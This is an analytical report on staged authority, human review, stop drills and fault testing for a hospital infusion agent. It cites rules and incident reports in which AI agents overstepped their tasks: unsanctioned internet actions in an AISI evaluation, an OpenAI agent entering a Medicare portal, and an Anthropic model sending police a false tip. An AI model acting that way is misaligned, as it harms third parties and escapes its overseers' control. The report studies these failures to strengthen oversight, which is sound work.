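The committee can decide the agent's final authority after the agent has started work. Guidance from cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, quoted by ASIS International, advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. Cheng and his co-authors describe four stages for AI agents in general, from an assistant that only recommends to full autonomy under human governance. They model these stages on the gradual automation of cars and would reduce human involvement only after measured improvement.

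For the infusion agent, the stages might look like this. The numbers are examples that a committee could argue about.

| Stage | Evidence needed first | Example criterion for entry | Example reason for demotion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent running: the agent only records its decisions | Matched pairs of staged cases | Both answers right in 80% of pairs | It sends any command to the pump |
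| Warnings | The silent record, which pharmacists judge along with a sample of orders the agent let through | It flags 80% of the dangerous orders they find, and 5% of its flags are right | Nurses dismiss nearly all its warnings, including the right ones |
| Holds | The record of warnings, and staged tests of how nurses review held orders | More than 2% of flags are right even at the low end of the margin of error, and reviewers catch half of the dangerous orders | Two or fewer of 100 holds are right |
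| Limited takeover: the agent may return heparin to the ordered rate for ten minutes if nobody answers | The rates it would have set during holds, and staged emergencies that end with a handover | No harmful rate in 300 independent cases | One harmful rate, or one failure to give the pump back |

At each stage, the agent should also record what it would have done with the next stage's authority. For example, while it can only hold orders, it can log the rate it would have set, and the committee can compare that with the rate the pharmacist chose. The log cannot show how nurses will respond to the new authority, so every promotion should begin as a trial.

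The entry criterion for holds uses the earlier threshold of about 2%. If 26 of 300 warnings are right, the true share is probably between 6% and 12%, well above that threshold. The criterion for a takeover is stricter because nobody reviews the dose before the agent sets it. The 300 cases without a failure would put an upper bound of about 1% on the agent's failure rate. The committee would have to stage most of these cases because tenfold heparin errors are rare.

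The takeover in the table is limited to a case where the agent can compare the nurse's rate with the doctor's order, and where a patient who gets the ordered rate by mistake for ten minutes is unlikely to suffer lasting harm. For noradrenaline in shock, the agent might never be allowed to do more than warn. The ladder also leaves out the veto, which the hospital could add for particular kinds of order if more than about 17% of the agent's flags on them are right.

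A drawback of starting with low-risk tasks is that a year of sound decisions about antibiotics is little evidence of how well the agent will decide about patients in shock. The hospital should therefore expand the agent's authority for one kind of order at a time. For example, the agent might be allowed to hold heparin orders while it can only warn about noradrenaline.

Demotion should require less evidence than promotion, since leaving a faulty agent in charge usually does more harm than suspending a good one. Under the table's rule for holds, an agent whose holds are right 8.7% of the time would fail in only about 0.6% of batches of 100 holds. If that share fell to 1%, it would fail in about 92% of batches. In the earlier example of 100,000 orders, the good agent would make about 11 batches of holds, so it would have roughly a 7% chance of being demoted needlessly.

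A count of right and wrong holds leaves out the dangerous orders the agent let through, so pharmacists have to keep checking a sample of the orders it did not hold. A serious miss should trigger a review. A new version of the model should go back to silent running until the hospital has retested it.

Someone also needs the power to demote the agent at night without calling a meeting. DIGIT reports that the NCSC wants organisations to name the people responsible for an agent before connecting it to real systems, and to ensure those people can intervene. But demotion is risky if nurses have stopped checking their entries, so the ward has to tell every shift that the holds are off.

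### What current rules require

Most current rules address people overriding machines. Of the four below, only the European aviation levels explicitly include a machine that a person cannot override.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". On a hospital ward, switching off the pump is not enough to meet that requirement.

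The article requires that somebody be able to reverse the agent's output, so a veto that nobody on duty could lift would be hard to reconcile with it. The Act lets the hospital assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so the person who can lift the veto could be the pharmacist rather than the nurse. The article does not say when a machine may overrule a person.

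An EU amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028, instead of August 2027, for AI in regulated products. The infusion agent would probably count as part of a medical device, in which case the later date would apply.

The AI Act leaves most of the rules for aircraft to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA's 2023 roadmap sorts AI systems into three levels, each with two parts. At level 1, the system supports a person's perception or decisions. At level 2, the person and the system work as a team, and the system may decide and act under the person's supervision. At level 3A, the system decides and acts but a person can override it. At level 3B, the strongest form of takeover, a person cannot override it.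 Including level 3B in the roadmap does not authorize such systems, and the detailed guidance that EASA published in 2024 covers only levels 1 and 2.

In August 2026 the NCSC published advice on agents after several incidents of AI models acting without authorisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace this interim advice. The advice recommends human oversight, tightly controlled access and sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment). Organisations should also be able to "pull the plug" quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. Gulf News adds that emergency controls may have to cut an agent's network access and its link to the computers that run its model, because stopping the agent's own processes may not be enough.

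In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order asking experts to recommend changes to state law, including a "kill switch" for the most advanced AI models. An independent organisation would continually check that the switch works (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). The order did not require companies to install one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully.

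Recommendations published in November would let California officials order an immediate shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an order would take effect before court review, although the developer could ask the court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature passes them.

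The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that companies would have to plan with cloud providers how to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. According to the plan, however, models already running on independent servers are difficult to disable.

California's proposal would let officials override companies and their models. It does not cover an agent that overrules a nurse, but it could still affect the ward. If the state shut down the model behind the infusion agent during a takeover, the agent would stop working while it was controlling the pump, so the backup program would have to run on the pump itself.

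## How those limits and checks are tested

An expiring hold, a second approver or a backup program can fail when the ward first needs it, even if its written design looks sound. The hospital can find these faults earlier by staging the failures that each one should catch.

| Test | What the hospital does | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors | Adds known mistakes to the reviewers' queue | The share of mistakes they catch |
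| Workload test | Changes how many requests each reviewer gets | How far that share falls as requests multiply |
| Stop drill | Orders the agent to stop in the middle of a task | The time from the order to the last effect |
| Fault injection | Gives the agent wrong, late or missing data | What the agent and the pump do next |

### Planted errors

Suppose the agent needs a pharmacist's approval for each override. To learn how many bad overrides she would catch, the hospital adds some to her queue, such as a proposal to block a justified dose of noradrenaline, and counts how many she rejects. As in the staged tests of the agent, the hospital also needs matching proposals that look alarming but are right. The planted cases should all involve invented patients, so that a wrong approval harms nobody.

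If she catches 18 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate is probably between 70% and 97%. Planting errors faster would narrow that range sooner, but she might start to expect them and become more careful than usual. If 2% of ordinary requests are bad, planting one error in every 50 requests roughly doubles the number of bad requests she sees. At that rate, with ten requests a day, planting 20 errors would take 100 days.

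Anthropic ran a test of this kind, which it describes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a practice environment, 1,053 paid professional testers approved or rejected commands from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected the command.

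Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, a program that blocks commands it rates as dangerous. The published totals are enough to work out how often the testers and the classifier made the same mistake.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of 6. Using both checks would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A hospital with two checks should therefore measure what they catch together rather than calculate it from their separate rates.

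Anthropic published these results to explain a change to its own product, and the testers had less at stake than a nurse caring for a real patient. The comparison also omits how often the classifier blocked safe commands. A classifier that blocked nine in ten commands at random would be unusable, but it would have done as well on this test.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the harm and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

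Once a vendor has tuned a check on known errors, the next test needs new errors. Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic strengthened it against the attacks that succeeded. Apollo then tested it on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks in this set that the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

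### Workload

Suppose 2% of override requests are bad, and the pharmacist catches 90% of the bad ones when she gets 10 requests a day but 50% when she gets 200.

| Requests a day | Bad requests a day | Share she catches | Bad requests she approves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.2 | 90% | 0.02 a day, or one every 50 days |
| 200 | 4 | 50% | 2 a day |

Twenty times as many requests lead to 100 times as many approved errors. Sending the reviewer fewer requests can therefore help even if some bad ones bypass her. Suppose a filter cuts the 200 requests to 50 and lets one of the four bad ones take effect without review. If her catch rate falls linearly between the two figures, she catches about 82% of the other three. About 1.6 bad overrides a day then take effect, including the one she never saw, compared with 2 before.

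The hospital would have to measure the real curve by randomly assigning different workloads and planting errors at each level. With 20 planted errors at each of two levels, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 50% in the share caught.

In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The classifier's rejection rate did not change. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but the testers who got through 50 requests before the dangerous one may also have been the fastest clickers from the start. Random assignment would separate these explanations.

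In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most of those commands may be safe, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness, and planted errors are needed to test for it. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. But some commands run without a prompt, because nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that approves certain commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. The hospital should therefore count bypassed reviews as well as wrong ones.

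### The case against relying on reviewers

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes the best-known case against treating a human reviewer as a safeguard. Green surveyed about 40 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests people cannot. He argues that such policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms. In 2025 he told the Financial Times that one cause of poor oversight is that reviewers have many cases and little time (excerpted by the University of Michigan's Ford School, 2025).

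Experiments on supervision give this argument some support. Walter (2023) cites one by Biermann and colleagues, in which people in an online laboratory could not identify and improve an algorithm's wrong recommendations. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, in The Straits Times, describes another at Volvo Cars, in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object. But most did not, and how often people catch errors clearly varies with the task. A pharmacist checking a heparin rate may do much better than a tester watching someone else's code, because the pharmacist knows the drug and can compare the rate with the doctor's order.

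Walter would use human monitors only where someone has shown that they prevent harm in the case at hand. With the figures used earlier for the hospital, holding orders was worthwhile only if reviewers caught at least 21% of the dangerous ones. If they caught 13.6%, the rate Anthropic's testers achieved, the holds would avert about 646 units of harm and cause 999. The hospital would then be better off without the holds, even though having them would let it tell a regulator that a nurse reviews every held order.

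Policymakers have been slow to require evidence that these checks work. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the safeguard that US policymakers are adopting almost by default. The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias, but a reviewer who knows about the bias can still miss an error.

Instead of approving each action, people can watch the agent and step in when necessary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that this can be effective oversight, and its data suggest that users move towards it with experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping)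 that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder read the same data less favourably and wrote that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The figures fit either reading, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption. The reasons for interrupting, which Claude classified, suggest that most interruptions were ordinary collaboration. In 32% of cases people were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

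To show that watching works better than approving, researchers would have to plant dangerous actions in both kinds of session and compare how many of those actions people stop in time. On the ward, watching also works only if someone has time to watch and can still reverse the action when she notices it.

### Stop drills

In a stop drill, someone orders the agent to stop while it is working, and the hospital times how long its work continues to have effects. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about military systems, gives the example of a screen that confirms a stop order while a helper program keeps redirecting shipments.

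A drill with the infusion agent, a test pump and an invented patient might go like this.

| Time after the nurse presses "stop" | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 second | The screen shows "stopped" |
| 3 seconds | The agent's program closes |
| 45 seconds | A helper sends the pump one last rate change |
| 60 seconds | The pump goes back to a safe rate |
| 9 minutes | The pharmacy cancels a stronger bag that the agent had ordered |

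The pump took 60 seconds to become safe, and the agent's last effect ended after nine minutes. Whether 60 seconds is fast enough depends on the patient. In the earlier example of falling blood pressure, the monitor had to raise the dose by the time the reading reached 63. If the latest reading is 70 and falling by 6 points a minute, the hospital has 70 seconds to get the higher dose running, ten more than the pump took in the drill.

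Eurasia Review warns that an average can hide occasional delays beyond a critical deadline. If 20 drills take 40 seconds each and one takes ten minutes, the average is 67 seconds, which also meets the deadline, even though the slow drill could have killed a patient. The hospital should report the slowest times and the share that ran late. Even if 60 varied drills all finish in time, up to about 5% of future stops could still be late, according to the bound for failure-free trials.

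The hospital should hold drills when stopping is hardest, such as at night, with a slow network and several helpers running. It should take the times from the pump and the pharmacy system, because the agent's log may leave out work the agent delegated. Each drill should also include a restart, so that staff practise checking which actions took effect before returning control to the agent.

### Fault injection

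In fault injection, testers deliberately corrupt a reading or block a message and record what happens. For the infusion agent, they might start with these four faults.

| Fault | Safe response | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The blood pressure reading freezes at 68 | The monitor notices that it has stopped changing and restores the last confirmed rate | The agent keeps lowering the dose while the real pressure falls |
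| Laboratory results arrive an hour late | The agent can only warn until new results arrive | It blocks potassium because of an old result |
| The chart gives the weight in pounds, labelled as kilograms | The agent asks someone to weigh the patient | It changes the dose again after the nurse has corrected it |
| The network loses the stop order | The pump gets no renewal of the agent's authority and goes to a safe rate | The pump keeps obeying the agent |

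A frozen reading is harder to detect than a missing one. A monitor that steps in when a reading falls to 63 would never react to one stuck at 68. Tests should therefore include plausible wrong values as well as blanks and error codes.

Tests that simulate a fault also need to reproduce the fault's other effects, which Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS did not do. When testers cut the network to the infusion agent, they should also cut it to the nurse's screen and the pharmacy if all three share it. Faults can also coincide by chance, so testers should try them in pairs. Ten faults make 45 pairs, which is few enough to test.

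For each fault, the hospital can record how long the agent kept its authority, what state the pump was left in and what the nurse saw on her screen. An article in Eurasia Review proposes requiring military contractors to demonstrate what their systems do when an input becomes unreliable, a service fails or an operator withdraws permission partway through a task. It reports no results from such tests. It also proposes that an operator who cannot tell whether control still works should reduce the system's permissions. On the ward, losing the pump's log could be a reason to limit the agent to warnings until the log is restored.

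### Incidents as unplanned tests

Recent incidents show how long it can take to detect and stop an agent when nobody has scheduled a drill. In each one, an agent acted outside its task and someone had to notice, though none of the agents had authority over people.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the intended solution look impossible. Some agents also found and used what an earlier one had left online, so the runs influenced one another. Given these conditions, ten in 122 is a poor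 estimate of how often agents would take such actions elsewhere.

The agent's activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. A drill that started with the order to stop would have tested only part of that hour and none of the three days before the alert.

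AISI says that its general monitoring caught the problem after the fact, and that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Material remained on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, after the runs were stopped, and AISI had to work with the company to remove it. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public project, but a human maintainer rejected it. Human review succeeded in this case, but one rejection isn't enough to estimate how often reviewers would catch such code.

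The delays were much longer when no monitoring caught the action at the time.

| Incident | Action | Discovery | Affected body told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI's cyber evaluation | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | Before AISI published its report |
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police from an Anthropic model | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

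In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a web portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. OpenAI discovered the access while reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face incident in July. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government had not noticed the access either, and that its investigation will also examine why.

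The warning then travelled slowly. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on OpenAI's account and the Guardian's reporting, says that OpenAI emailed a public inbox which staff checked once a day. Staff read the message on 11 September, told the country's cyber agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In its drills, the hospital could also time how long an alert from the vendor takes to reach a nurse who can act on it.

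In October 2026 Anthropic reported further unintended actions by its models, including exploiting basic software flaws, submitting forms and bypassing restrictions on public data (Ghaffary, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade creating accounts and entering personal data, among other things, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

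The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic discovered the problem 72 days after the event and then stopped the automated testing behind the tip. Anthropic has since restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its controls work, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, added earlier, that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a check could cut detection time from weeks to seconds, but only for the kinds of action it recognises.

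### Successes and failures that nobody sees

Incident reports cannot show how often the checks work, because blocked actions rarely become incidents. Suppose four harmful actions get past a limit in a year. The reports would look the same whether agents attempted 40 such actions, in which case the limit stopped 90%, or 40,000, in which case it stopped 99.99%.

The hospital can count some of these successes by logging every command that a limit blocks and having pharmacists judge a sample. The number of blocks alone doesn't show how many were justified. About 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, include a command that the classifier refused, and Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. Many of those refusals could equally have been needless.

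Some failures also stay hidden. Anthropic first searched its cybersecurity transcripts in July but later found that it had missed a set containing a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found all four known incidents again. That is reassuring, but a scan that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

Comparing two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. Suppose pharmacists reviewing a sample of orders find 20 bad overrides in a month, staff reports reveal 15, and ten appear in both. The staff reports include half of the overrides the pharmacists found. If they include half of all bad overrides, there were about 30 in total, and both searches missed five. The estimate is too low if the same overrides are hard for everyone to find. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident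 because it left out a set of transcripts, and a second reviewer working from the same list of transcripts would have missed it too.
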